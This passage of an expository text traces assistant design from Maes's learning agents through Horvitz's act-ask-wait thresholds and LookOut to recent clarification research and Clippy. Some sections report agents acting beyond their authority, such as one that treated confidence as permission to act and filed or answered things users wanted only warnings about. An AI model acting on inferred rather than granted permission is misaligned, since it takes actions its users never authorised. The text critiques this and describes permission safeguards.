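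Fleming and Cohen objected that the user then had to notice that nothing had happened and file the message by hand. This is a little unfair to the original design, which showed an unsure cartoon face in the corner of the screen and let the user ask to see the agent's best guess. But the agent could not ask the useful question, "David or Hockey?"

Fleming and Cohen's solution was a third threshold, called "bother". When the top scores were close, the agent would calculate how much it needed an answer, based on how important the actions were and how often it had recently interrupted the user. If the result passed the bother threshold, the agent would ask. Otherwise it would add the question to a box in the corner of the screen for the user to open when convenient. Once the user answered, it would offer to make a rule, such as filing everything about the hockey pool under Hockey, whoever sent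 it. The proposed design let the agent choose between acting, suggesting, asking at once and asking later, but Fleming and Cohen didn't report a test of it.

### What the tests showed

Kozierok and Maes (1992) reported the main test of the calendar agent in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*. They invented a research group of a professor, her director and six students, and gave each person a regular schedule and preferred meeting times. They based most of the group on real people, but made up a few members because several of the real people had very similar preferences. They then wrote several months of meeting requests, decided how each person would respond and presented the requests to seven agents.

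The agents' first five predictions were essentially random, so Kozierok and Maes left them out of their graphs. After that, the agents made far fewer mistakes as they gained experience. Their confidence in correct predictions tended to rise, while their confidence in wrong ones stayed low. The low confidence in wrong predictions matters more for the thresholds than the drop in mistakes, because an agent that is often wrong can still be useful if low confidence keeps it from offering its wrong predictions. One agent's task was easier than its user's complex preferences would suggest, because the user disliked regular weekly meetings. The agent therefore saw many similar one-off requests and could quickly work out which features mattered.

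The agents also worked together twice to find a time for the whole group to meet. They exchanged lists of free times, rated each time by predicting how their users would respond, and gave more weight to the preferences of people the others considered important. Everyone could accept both chosen times. The second was less convenient for two people, but a manual check found no better time.

These results are encouraging for a prototype, but they come from simulated users whose answers the researchers had written to fit a set of preferences. Real people change their minds, accept meetings out of guilt and forget what they did last time. Maes and Kozierok expected such inconsistencies to slow the agents down. When they published their 1993 paper, they had begun testing the calendar agent on people in their own office but had not started testing the mail agent on real users. The simulation also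 couldn't show how people would feel when an agent declined a meeting for them.

In a later study, *User–Interface Agent Interaction*, Schiaffino and Amandi (2004) surveyed 42 people, many of whom had used agents built by the researchers' own group. Asked when an agent could act for them, 45% said only when they knew exactly what it was going to do, and 36% said only when they had asked it to. Many said they would get really angry if the agent took a wrong action, which supports setting the do-it threshold higher. But the survey recorded only what people said they wanted, and some of them had used nothing more advanced than the assistants in Microsoft Office.

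*Polite Personal Agents* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2006), a second study, found that an agent using confidence thresholds alone chose the right kind of help less often than one that also learned what kind of help each user wanted. On calendar data that the researchers built from interviews with 12 people, the first agent was right about 60% of the time and the second about 70%.

The gap is modest, and the data came from stated preferences, not from people at work. The gap arose because, when a scheduling problem came up often, the confidence-based agent became sure of the solution and suggested it or carried it out, even for people who only wanted a warning. The agent treated high confidence about what the user would do as permission to do it. A person may know exactly how their boss would answer a letter and still have no right to send the reply. Users could reduce the problem by raising the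 do-it threshold, but a single number for each kind of action couldn't capture a preference that depended on the situation.

### Did gradual learning keep the user in control?

Maes and Kozierok accepted Shneiderman's argument that a sophisticated, autonomous agent would leave users feeling that they had lost control and no longer understood what was happening. They therefore started with an agent that could do almost nothing. Users would do the work themselves at first, then compare the agent's suggestions with their own choices, and hand over more only as they learned how it made decisions and came to trust it.

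Because the agent kept individual examples, it could justify a suggestion by pointing to similar messages and what the user had done with them. When a user rejected a suggestion about a meeting, the calendar agent asked whether it had misjudged the importance of a person or topic, and adjusted its ratings. Users could also teach the mail clerk directly by making a dummy message with only the sender filled in and dragging it into the right folder. This is close to the control Shneiderman wanted, because the user states an intention through a visible action.

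But learning can be less gradual than Maes and Kozierok hoped. Suppose the owner accepts the suggestion to file the plumber's invoice under House. When the next invoice arrives, the plumber's is its nearest neighbour, at a distance of perhaps 0.1, and replaces the accountant's "Receipts" in the nearest five. The reconstructed formula now gives a confidence of about 0.97, which is above the do-it threshold of 0.9 that the owner chose, so the agent files the new invoice without asking. One click has moved the agent from suggesting to acting at a moment the owner didn't choose, and they may not realise this until they read the list of actions.

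The agent also kept changing, because it recalculated its weights at quiet times, such as overnight, and deleted its oldest examples when its memory was full. This let it adapt to the user's changing habits, but a user who had learned to predict its behavior might find it less predictable months later. By then the user might also be less forgiving. In Schiaffino and Amandi's survey, 90% of people said they tolerated an agent's mistakes more at the beginning than after working with it for a long time.

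### Kasbah and limits set in advance

In Kasbah, the marketplace from Maes's group, users specified parameters to guide and constrain their agents, such as the price limits and deadline for the U2 album (Chavez and Maes, *Kasbah*). *Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998) describes a later version in which agents could both negotiate and close deals for their owners. Because an agent's authority came from the user's limits and not from learned habits, it could be useful on its first day.

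The lowest price guaranteed that the agent would not accept less than $9, however badly it bargained. A high do-it threshold should mean that a mail agent makes fewer mistakes, but it didn't limit how bad any one of them could be. Even with a lowest price, the seller could still do badly, by getting $9 from someone who would have paid $11. Setting limits also works only when people can say what they want in advance. Most people can name a lowest price for an album, but would struggle to write down everything that determines whether they accept a meeting.

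The calendar agent could use both methods. Kozierok and Maes suggested that users might let it answer an invitation without checking with them only if its confidence was high enough and the meeting was at least a set time away. The agent would choose the answer from what it had learned, and the fixed limit would leave the user time to find and correct a mistake before the meeting.

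## How can expected utility tell an assistant to act, ask or wait?

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants can estimate the expected utility of each option and choose the option with the highest. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Maes and Kozierok's mail clerk compared a number with thresholds that its users had to pick themselves. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, showed how to calculate such thresholds from what the user gains if the assistant guesses right and loses if it guesses wrong.

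### Acting or waiting

Suppose an email proposes lunch on Thursday, and the assistant can open the user's calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz writes G for the goal the user may have, which here is to make the appointment, and E for the evidence, such as the words in the email. The probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence, is p(G|E), or p for short. The assistant either acts (A) or doesn't, and the user either has the goal or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility between 0 and 1. With invented numbers, and with ¬ meaning "not", they might be:

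| | User wants the appointment (G) | User doesn't want it (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Act (A) | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0.2 |
| Wait (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.9 |

The worst outcome is an unwanted appointment, which covers the email until the user deletes it. If the assistant waits, a user who wanted the appointment has to make it by hand, and a user who didn't can keep reading without interruption.

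The expected utilities of the two options are:

- Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)
- Waiting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

On a graph with p along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. Acting starts at 0.2 and climbs to 1, while waiting starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4. The point where they cross is the threshold probability, p*. Setting the two expressions equal and gathering the terms gives:

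p × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants it, which is 0.6 here. The bracket on the right is the harm of acting when the user doesn't, which is 0.7. Solving for p gives:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}

The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. In the example it is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, so the assistant should make the appointment if the probability that the user wants it is at least 0.54. If the harm were nine times the benefit, the threshold would be 0.9.

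The threshold depends on the user's situation, and Horvitz gives three examples. It rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm. It falls when the user has a large screen, because an unwanted window may not cover what they are reading. It also falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the assistant fails to help.

### Asking first

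Asking, which Horvitz calls dialog (D), adds a third line to the graph. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it is also less convenient than a wanted action that simply happens. Suppose that u(D,G) is 0.85 and u(D,¬G) is 0.75. The same algebra gives two new thresholds:

- Between waiting and asking: [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)]} = 0.15/0.60 = 0.25
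- Between asking and acting: [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)]} = 0.55/0.70 = 0.79

So the assistant should wait when p is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.79, and act when it is higher. The expected utilities at three probabilities show the pattern:

| p | Wait | Ask | Act | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.28 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Ask |
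| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.92 | Act |

When an assistant can ask, the earlier threshold of 0.54 for acting rather than waiting no longer matters. An assistant that is 60% sure should ask, although it should act if its only alternative is to wait.

Now suppose the user is busy with something else. A needless question becomes more annoying, so u(D,¬G) falls to 0.6. An unwanted appointment also becomes worse, so u(A,¬G) falls to 0, the bottom of the scale. The thresholds become 0.40 and 0.80. The assistant should now stay quiet in many cases where it would have asked before, but it needs only slightly more confidence to act, because asking has become worse too.

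"Busy" can also mean rushed, which lowers the threshold for asking instead of raising it. If the original user is short of time and u(¬A,G) falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the assistant should start asking at 0.19 instead of 0.25. People with a deadline are often both absorbed and rushed, so detecting only that someone is busy isn't enough to determine which way to move the threshold.

In some cases, asking is not the best option at any probability. Comparing the three options at p*, where acting and waiting are equally good, shows whether this is so. In the original example, acting and waiting are each worth 0.63 at p* and asking is worth 0.80, so asking is sometimes best. If answering were so tiresome that both utilities of asking fell by 0.2, asking would be worth only 0.60 at p*. It would beat waiting only at probabilities above 0.58 and acting only below 0.50, and no probability meets both conditions.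 The assistant should then switch directly from waiting to acting at 0.54.

### LookOut

Horvitz tried these ideas in LookOut, a program that added scheduling help to Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment, and compared it with the thresholds. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. It could interpret phrases such as "grab lunch" and "within a couple of weeks", and used the date of the message to work out that "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today.

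The probability came from a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort texts. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not. LookOut then kept learning from its user. If the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another relevant example.

Users could run LookOut in several ways:

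- In manual mode it did nothing until the user clicked its icon. The user could have it put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in, and could point at the icon to see what it would have done.
- In the basic automated mode it opened Outlook's windows and filled them in by itself, with ordinary dialog boxes for its questions.
- In "social-agent" mode an animated character asked the questions aloud and listened for answers such as "yeah", "do it" or "go away".

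The red check mark was the cleverest of these features, because it showed people how often LookOut would have been right before they let it act. Maes and Kozierok wanted trust to grow in a similar way. The talking character got more publicity, and Horvitz demonstrated LookOut in a widely broadcast television commercial in 1998. He wanted the character to behave like a courteous butler. If the user ignored a question, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer if the probability was high or if the user said "hmmm". LookOut also waited before making offers so that people had time to read, and a small timing study was the basis for these delays.

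When LookOut couldn't find a specific day and time in a message, it showed the whole week, or another period that fitted the message better, and let the user choose. This saved the user less work than a correct appointment would have, but it was much less likely to be wrong than a guess at the exact time.

The 1999 paper doesn't report a controlled trial comparing people who used LookOut with people who used plain Outlook, so it can't show that LookOut saved more time on good guesses than it lost on bad ones. Horvitz argues that LookOut reduced the number of steps needed to schedule a meeting, which is plausible because even a wrong guess usually opened the calendar near the right place.

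### The twelve principles

The calculation is only part of the paper, which also lists twelve principles for combining automation with direct manipulation. They fall into four groups:

- *Deciding whether to automate.* The automation should offer real value over what people can do by direct manipulation (principle 1).
- *Choosing what to do.* The program should take account of its uncertainty about the user's goals and of where the user's attention is, weigh the costs and benefits of acting, and ask when a question would settle something important (2 to 5).
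- *Keeping mistakes cheap.* Users should be able to start and stop the service easily. Wrong guesses should cost little, the program should do less when it is less sure, and users should be able to finish or correct its work (6 to 9).
- *Working together over time.* The program should behave politely, remember what it and the user have recently dealt with, and keep learning (10 to 12).

The principles for limiting the harm from mistakes also change the utilities in the calculation. If a single click removes an unwanted appointment, u(A,¬G) might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The threshold for acting then falls from 0.79 to 0.50, so the assistant can help more often without getting any better at guessing. An icon that starts the service on request raises the threshold instead. It increases u(¬A,G), because a user whom the assistant failed to help can get help with one click.

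### Who chooses the utilities?

Nobody can measure directly whether an unwanted appointment is worth 0.2 or 0.3, but the difference matters little. Using 0.3 would lower the threshold for acting from 0.79 to 0.75, and near a threshold the two options are almost equally good. Misjudging how annoying a question is matters far more. In the example, asking gives the user 0.15 less utility than the best outcome, whether or not they want the appointment. If the loss were only 0.05, the assistant should ask whenever p was between 0.08 and 0.93. A designer who slightly underestimates how much people dislike questions could therefore build an assistant that asks far too often.

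The designer's interests may also differ from the user's. LookOut came with default utilities, and a company that wants people to use a feature has a reason to set the harm of unwanted offers too low. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that take the initiative, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn against automatically maximising engagement or the acceptance of offers. Their formula weighs benefits, including long-term outcomes that the user endorses, against drawbacks such as interruptions, questions, mistakes and loss of privacy. This is better than counting clicks, but somebody still has to choose the weight given to each item.

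Horvitz let users change LookOut's utilities or set the two thresholds directly. He pointed out that anyone who sets a threshold is implicitly making a judgement about utilities. If the mail clerk's confidence had been a true probability, an owner who set the do-it threshold at 0.9 would have been treating a misfiled message as nine times as bad as a correctly filed one was good.

This is a good reply for a single service with a settled user. Two thresholds are easier to choose than six utilities, and people can adjust them after seeing a few mistakes. But thresholds set by hand don't change with the situation. Someone who chose 0.25 and 0.79 on a quiet morning would still get a question at 0.30 during urgent work, when the assistant should wait until 0.40.

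Recent papers have proposed settings that people may find easier to understand. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a word budget, with no penalty for messages up to a certain length and a steadily rising penalty beyond it. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting people limit how many questions an assistant asks, postpone questions, or name situations in which it mustn't interrupt. Most people could probably say that they will answer three questions a day, but they would struggle to assign a question a penalty of 0.15.

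### What if the probabilities are wrong?

The thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the user wants help with about 80% of the messages given a probability of 0.8.

LookOut's training data shows how this can go wrong. Half of the original messages were relevant to the calendar, but in a real inbox the share might be one in ten. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated for the training messages and gives a new message a 0.8 probability of being relevant, or odds of four to one. Irrelevant messages outnumber relevant ones nine to one in the real inbox, so the true odds are four to nine and the true probability is 0.31. The assistant makes the appointment, which has an expected utility of 0.45, when asking would have had an expected utility of 0.78. Horvitz doesn't mention a correction, although LookOut's continued learning could have reduced the problem.

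Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant can detect when people reject its bad offers, but not whether they needed help when it stayed silent. LookOut often could detect this, because a user who wanted an appointment would open the calendar by hand.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, provide evidence that bad probabilities can make a calculated threshold worse than a crude one. Their system offers help if the probability that the user will accept it exceeds this threshold:

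C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, C_FN is the cost of failing to offer wanted help, and p_need is the probability that the user needs help. If the user certainly needs help, the formula reduces to Horvitz's, which divides the harm by the harm plus the benefit. The threshold rises as the need becomes less certain.

They tried three rules on a language model without calibrating its probabilities first. The test used recorded streams of coding, writing and everyday computer activity:

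| Rule | Wanted help that it offered | Share of offers that were false alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 92.4% | 28.2% | 80.7 |
| Threshold from the two costs | 38.5% | 40.3% | 46.8 |
| Threshold from the costs and need | 72.4% | 31.7% | 70.3 |

The F1 score combines the chance of offering help when it is wanted with the share of offers that are wanted. It isn't quite a fair test of a rule that treats some errors as worse than others, since such a rule may, by design, miss some chances to help to avoid bothering people. But a more cautious rule should at least make a smaller share of unwanted offers, and this one made a larger share.

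Fu and colleagues then trained the model to estimate need and acceptance separately. With the formula, it scored 85.1, and a final correction to the probabilities raised this to 86.6. So the calculation can beat a fixed threshold, but only after work to make the probabilities trustworthy. Three language models judged whether each offer was wanted. They agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample, which is good but leaves some doubt about small differences in score.

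### Which question is worth asking?

Horvitz's graph covers one possible goal and one question about it. An assistant built on a language model may have to consider many goals and could ask almost anything, so it needs a way to compare questions.

In the example, the utilities of asking, 0.85 and 0.75, are what the user would get if the assistant learned the truth and then did the right thing (1 or 0.9), minus 0.15 for the trouble of answering. Asking is useful only because the answer may change what the assistant does. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information. When p is 0.54, the assistant can expect 0.63 without asking and 0.95 once it has the answer, so the information is worth 0.32, more than the 0.15 subtracted for the trouble of answering. When p is 0.95, the information is worth only 0.035, so the assistant should act without asking.

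Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general version for any number of goals. The assistant has a probability for each goal and a utility for each action under each goal. For every question it might ask, it goes through these steps:

1. It finds the action with the highest expected utility now.
2. It imagines each possible answer, updates its probabilities as if the user had given that answer, and finds the best action again.
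3. It averages the utilities of those best actions, weighted by how likely each answer is.
4. It subtracts the result of step 1 and then the cost of asking.

If any question comes out above zero, the assistant asks the best one and repeats the process. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose an email proposes lunch on Thursday or Friday, at a café or at the office. The assistant is certain that the user wants an appointment, but considers both days equally likely, and both places too. An appointment on the right day has a utility of 1 and one on the wrong day 0.2, and the place makes no difference to the calendar entry. If the assistant guesses the day, the expected utility is 0.6. Asking about the day would raise this to 1, a gain of 0.4, or 0.25 after subtracting 0.15 for asking. Asking about the place would remove as much uncertainty, but it would waste the user's time because the assistant would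 still have to guess the day.

Another approach is to choose questions by information gain, or how much they reduce uncertainty about the goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes this as a remedy for models that ask safe, generic questions. This is better than asking at random, but information gain on its own can't distinguish between the day and the place. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a test of this distinction. Each task is an optimisation problem with some facts missing, so a solver can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best plan. As a control, the test includes facts that leave the plan unchanged.

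Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on ambiguous questions, such as ones whose answer depends on which year the user means. When the assistant's first answer was final, asking by information gain gave answers about as accurate as those from their value-of-information method, or slightly more accurate. But with one model, the methods based on reducing uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a second test, an assistant planned cooking tasks for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The value-of-information method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask good ones, which satisfied 44%.

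They also tested what happens if the user can correct the assistant after it acts. Their method then asked fewer questions, and its total number of questions and corrections was lower, while every other method's total was higher. This fits Horvitz's graph. In the appointment example, u(A,¬G) rises to 0.75 if correcting a mistake is no more trouble than answering a question. Acting is then at least as good as asking at every probability, although people can correct only the mistakes they notice.

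Language models played the users in all of these tests, so the results show how well the method handles a stated penalty for asking, but can't show whether that penalty is realistic. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it may reject a question whose answer is useful only when combined with the answer to a second.

Dong and colleagues' results show another weakness. In one test, an assistant played a guessing game about animals and also diagnosed illnesses, with a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal. They compared their method with the best alternative they could find by trying many settings, at five different costs per question. These are the total scores with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

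| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Dong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative changed with the cost of asking, which is a problem for anyone who sets a confidence threshold by hand. The value-of-information method adapted without tuning and won at the three lower costs. But at the highest cost it did worse than never asking, an option it always had. With accurate estimates it would have done at least as well as never asking on average, so it must have overestimated the value of its questions. The model's probabilities were also less well calibrated for illnesses than for animals, which is worrying because the decisions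 about illnesses mattered most. Dong and colleagues report that, across all their tests, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

### More than three options

Real assistants can do more than act, ask or wait. Tang and colleagues show that Horvitz's graph can include any number of options, as long as each option's utility is a linear function of the same probability. The assistant chooses the option with the highest utility at the current probability. For example, it could show a draft appointment that the user can accept with one click or ignore. If the draft has a utility of 0.95 when the user wants the appointment and 0.6 when they don't, the assistant should wait when the probability that they want it is below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.60, show the draft between 0.60 and 0.89, and act above 0.89. Without the draft option, the assistant would ask in the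 lower part of the 0.60 to 0.89 range and act in the upper part.

Waiting is also more valuable than it appears in Horvitz's table, which treats it as a final choice. An assistant that stays silent now can still help in a minute, perhaps with better evidence. Tang and colleagues include this chance in the value of silence, so an assistant should sometimes wait even when acting now would be better than never acting. The value of waiting can also change during a task. Fu and colleagues note that missed help does more harm as a deadline approaches and that an unneeded offer does less harm when someone is visibly stuck, though their own formula uses fixed values for both.

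An and colleagues argue that two identical probabilities can call for different responses. A home assistant may be 80% sure that someone wants the lights dimmed because that person has often dimmed them in the same situation, or because most other people do. They would let the assistant dim the lights in the first case but only suggest it in the second. They also think an assistant should stop trying to learn a fixed preference from someone who doesn't have one, and could instead alternate between acceptable options or choose the one that is easiest to reverse. For a single decision, though, two well-calibrated probabilities of 80% justify the same action. The cases differ in what the assistant would learn for next time by asking. A person who likes variety can still say what they want tonight, but the answer won't help much tomorrow. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test these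 ideas.

Permission is a more serious gap in Horvitz's calculation. Schiaffino and Amandi found that an agent could be sure what its user would do and still have no right to do it. A designer could give unauthorised actions a very low utility, but a large enough benefit might still outweigh that penalty. Tang and colleagues instead remove these actions before comparing utilities. Their assistant keeps a record of what the user has explicitly permitted. It can ask for more permission, but it can't infer permission from the user's behaviour. They also exclude any action with too high a chance of severe harm. This is a clear improvement for actions such as spending money or sending messages, where an assistant needs permission even if it is right about what the user wants.

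Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, also first rules out actions that aren't permitted. Among the permitted actions that would do the job adequately, the assistant should then choose the one that changes the least, uses the fewest resources and is easiest to reverse. For the lunch email, this favours only adding a calendar entry over also booking a restaurant and replying to the sender. Ferreira's assistant can also monitor a situation, defer its response or pass the matter to someone else. He imagines one that receives a critical warning from work, a burst of messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours, all at about the same time. Each might justify an interruption on its own, so a separate calculation for each could produce three interruptions in a row. The assistant therefore has to compare the three with one another as well as with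 staying silent. The paper is purely theoretical, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as adequate.

An assistant can also now act without interrupting the user. LookOut's help appeared on the user's screen, so an unwanted action was also an unwanted interruption. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) treats what work to do, when to do it and how far to take it as connected but separate decisions, and allows for work while the user is away. An assistant could draft an appointment overnight and mention it in the morning. An unwanted draft would waste some computing time and a moment of the user's attention, so u(A,¬G) is much higher than it was for LookOut.

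Some designers have removed an option instead of adding one. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), the assistant can look at information but can't change anything until the user accepts a proposal, so it can only wait or propose. In the lunch example, removing the option to act unprompted would lower the user's utility by at most 0.15, when the assistant was certain and asked anyway. This is a small loss in exchange for protection against unwanted actions, provided that people read the proposals before accepting them. But once the user accepts, the assistant works alone across all the apps in the task and reports back only when it has finished or found the job impossible. One acceptance therefore covers many actions, including some that neither the user nor the assistant had foreseen when the user accepted.

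## Can software tell what its user wants?

Software can often tell what its user is doing, but it can less easily tell whether the user wants help. Horvitz's calculation needs the probability that the user has a given goal. LookOut could estimate this from the words of an email, but a program that helps people with spreadsheets often has only clicks, keystrokes and pauses to go on. Lumière, a project that Horvitz and his colleagues began at Microsoft in 1993, aimed to estimate users' goals from this kind of evidence, a task known as goal inference. Their work contributed to the Office Assistant, the cartoon paper clip better known as Clippy.

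### The experts in the other room

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early study in the project that tested whether a person could tell what a software user wanted. People with varying skill in Excel worked through some spreadsheet tasks. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would follow what they did and occasionally guess how to help, with its advice appearing on a second monitor. Excel experts in a soundproofed room actually typed the advice while watching a copy of the user's screen. The experts didn't know what tasks the users had been given.

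The experts could identify users' goals, but with difficulty. They were typically unsure what the user was trying to do and whether a particular piece of advice would be worth sending. Sometimes the answer came to them with an "Aha!" after a period of confusion. Horvitz and colleagues don't give a success rate, so designers can't use the study to determine how accurate a program must be to match a person. But the study suggests that much of the difficulty came from the evidence, because people who knew Excel well were still often unsure after watching every click.

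Bad advice misled users, who read it carefully and often took it seriously even though they had been told that the system was experimental. Suppose a user wants to sort a list, and the expert wrongly guesses that they want to filter it. The user reads the advice and opens the filter menu to see if it helps. The expert sees the menu open, concludes that the guess was right and sends more advice about filters. Horvitz and colleagues observed this kind of false confirmation, which led users further from their goal. A program that learns from its users' reactions can make the same mistake, since people sometimes click on a suggestion only because it is there.

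With practice, the experts offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps and began it with a condition, such as "if you are trying to do x". A condition lets the user reject irrelevant advice after reading a few words. These habits reduced the harm from wrong guesses but did not make the guesses more accurate.

### From a pause to a probability

The study helped the researchers identify six kinds of evidence about what a user needed:

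- *Searching.* The user opens one menu after another, scrolls around or clicks on parts of the screen that do nothing.
- *Attention.* The user selects an object or lingers over part of the document.
- *Hesitation.* The user suddenly pauses or slows down after a busy period.
- *Unwanted effects.* The user undoes a command, or closes a dialog box soon after opening it without using it.
- *Inefficiency.* The user takes a long route to something that has a shortcut.
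- *Content.* The document itself contains clues, although the first prototypes made little use of them.

Excel wasn't designed to report any of this, so its developers made a special version that passed on some of the user's mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers then wrote a small language for combining these actions into patterns such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering".

A single pattern of behavior is weak evidence of what a user wants. People pause when they are stuck, but also when they are thinking or the phone rings. Lumière therefore combined its evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some things affect the probability of others. In one small part of the network, the task's difficulty and the user's expertise affect the chance that the user would welcome help. A user who would welcome help is more likely to pause and to search the menus. A distracted user is also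 more likely to pause, so not every pause counts as a sign of trouble.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any evidence, that the user would welcome help.

| Evidence | Probability if the user wants help | Probability if the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Menu search | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The odds that the user wants help start at 1 to 9. A pause is three times as likely if the user wants help, so it raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25. A menu search is five times as likely, so it raises them to 15 to 9, a probability of about 0.63. This assumes that pausing and searching are otherwise unrelated. If the user had just answered the phone, a pause would be about equally likely whether or not they wanted help, so it would barely change the odds. The menu search alone would then give odds of 5 to 9, a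 probability of about 0.36.

Old evidence has to count for less, because the user may already have solved the problem that made them search. Experts specified how long each kind of evidence should keep its full weight and how quickly it should then fade, sometimes as a half-life measured in user actions. As evidence fades, its probabilities move towards those for not having seen it. In the example, the probability of *not* searching the menus is 0.5 if the user wants help and 0.9 if they don't. After one half-life of fading, the two probabilities for the search have moved halfway to these values and both equal 0.5, so the search no longer affects the estimate. If the pause is still fresh, the probability that the user wants help is back to 0.25. As the search fades further, that probability falls to about 0.16, because the lack of a recent search is weak evidence that the user doesn't want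 help.

The program also had to infer what the user needed help with. The Excel prototype calculated probabilities for about 40 problems the user might have, and updated them if the user typed a question. It also kept a lasting profile of the tasks the user had completed and the help topics they had read, so it could account for their growing skill.

When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with the most likely topics. In one demonstration, this happened after the user had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. The window included a slider, which *Lumiere Project* calls a "volume control". Users could move it towards "bother me less" to raise the threshold, or towards "bother me more" to lower it. The window didn't interrupt their typing, and if they ignored it, it showed an apology and disappeared. The program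 then offered no more unprompted help until its list of likely topics changed.

### What Microsoft put in Office 97

Microsoft released the Office Assistant in January 1997. By the researchers' own account, it covered many more problems than the prototype but used much less evidence about each user:

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals considered | About 40 problems | Up to thousands in each program |
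| User's skill | A lasting profile | No profile |
| User's actions | Combinations of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed separately from actions |
| Inferred help appeared | On request, or when the probability passed the user's threshold | Only on request |

The Assistant's Bayesian models could therefore be useful only to people who asked for help. Steven Sinofsky, who helped lead the Office team, gives an example in his Microsoft blog post *More about learning from the past*. If someone clicked Print, then Cancel, then Print again, and then clicked on the Assistant, it could suggest help with printing.

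The unrequested tips came from what Horvitz calls a relatively simple system of rules. He writes that his team was concerned about this plan because they thought the tips would distract people. Microsoft's *WD97*, a support article for Word 97, lists some of the triggers. If the user typed "Dear Mom," and pressed Enter, the Assistant appeared with the message "It looks like you're writing a letter. Would you like help?" Drawing a box with plus signs and hyphens produced a tip about tables, and starting list items with dashes produced one about bullet points.

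Sinofsky blames the inference more than Horvitz does. In his memoir, *Hardcore Software*, he writes that the artificial intelligence wasn't good enough to decide when to step in, because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. He was hurt when the Microsoft researcher behind the Bayesian technology told *The Economist* that the product hadn't used enough of it. They could both be right. The famous tips came from fixed rules, so their failure is weak evidence about Lumière's inference. But Horvitz and colleagues don't report a trial of the prototype's unprompted help, so there is also no good evidence that people would have liked it.

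### Why did people dislike Clippy?

Opinion of the Assistant was split about evenly, according to Kennedy (2004), a blogger who drew on an account by Chris Pratley, a manager at Microsoft. Pratley wrote that pleasing 50% of people wasn't good enough when many of the others strongly disliked it. Horvitz's calculation uses the same reasoning. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in 2001 (Fortune, 2016).

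Sinofsky calls the letter tip "the mistake". Someone who types "Dear Mom," is almost certainly writing a letter, so the tip's guess was nearly always right. But most people writing to their mother don't need help, and the rule couldn't identify the ones who did. Those who clicked "Yes" got a complicated series of options, most of which went unused. In *IA and the MS Office Paperclip*, a mailing-list post, Tuohy (2004) complained that the Assistant might detect that he was writing a letter but usually couldn't identify exactly what he was trying to do. He was only one user, but the triggers in Microsoft's support article back up his complaint.

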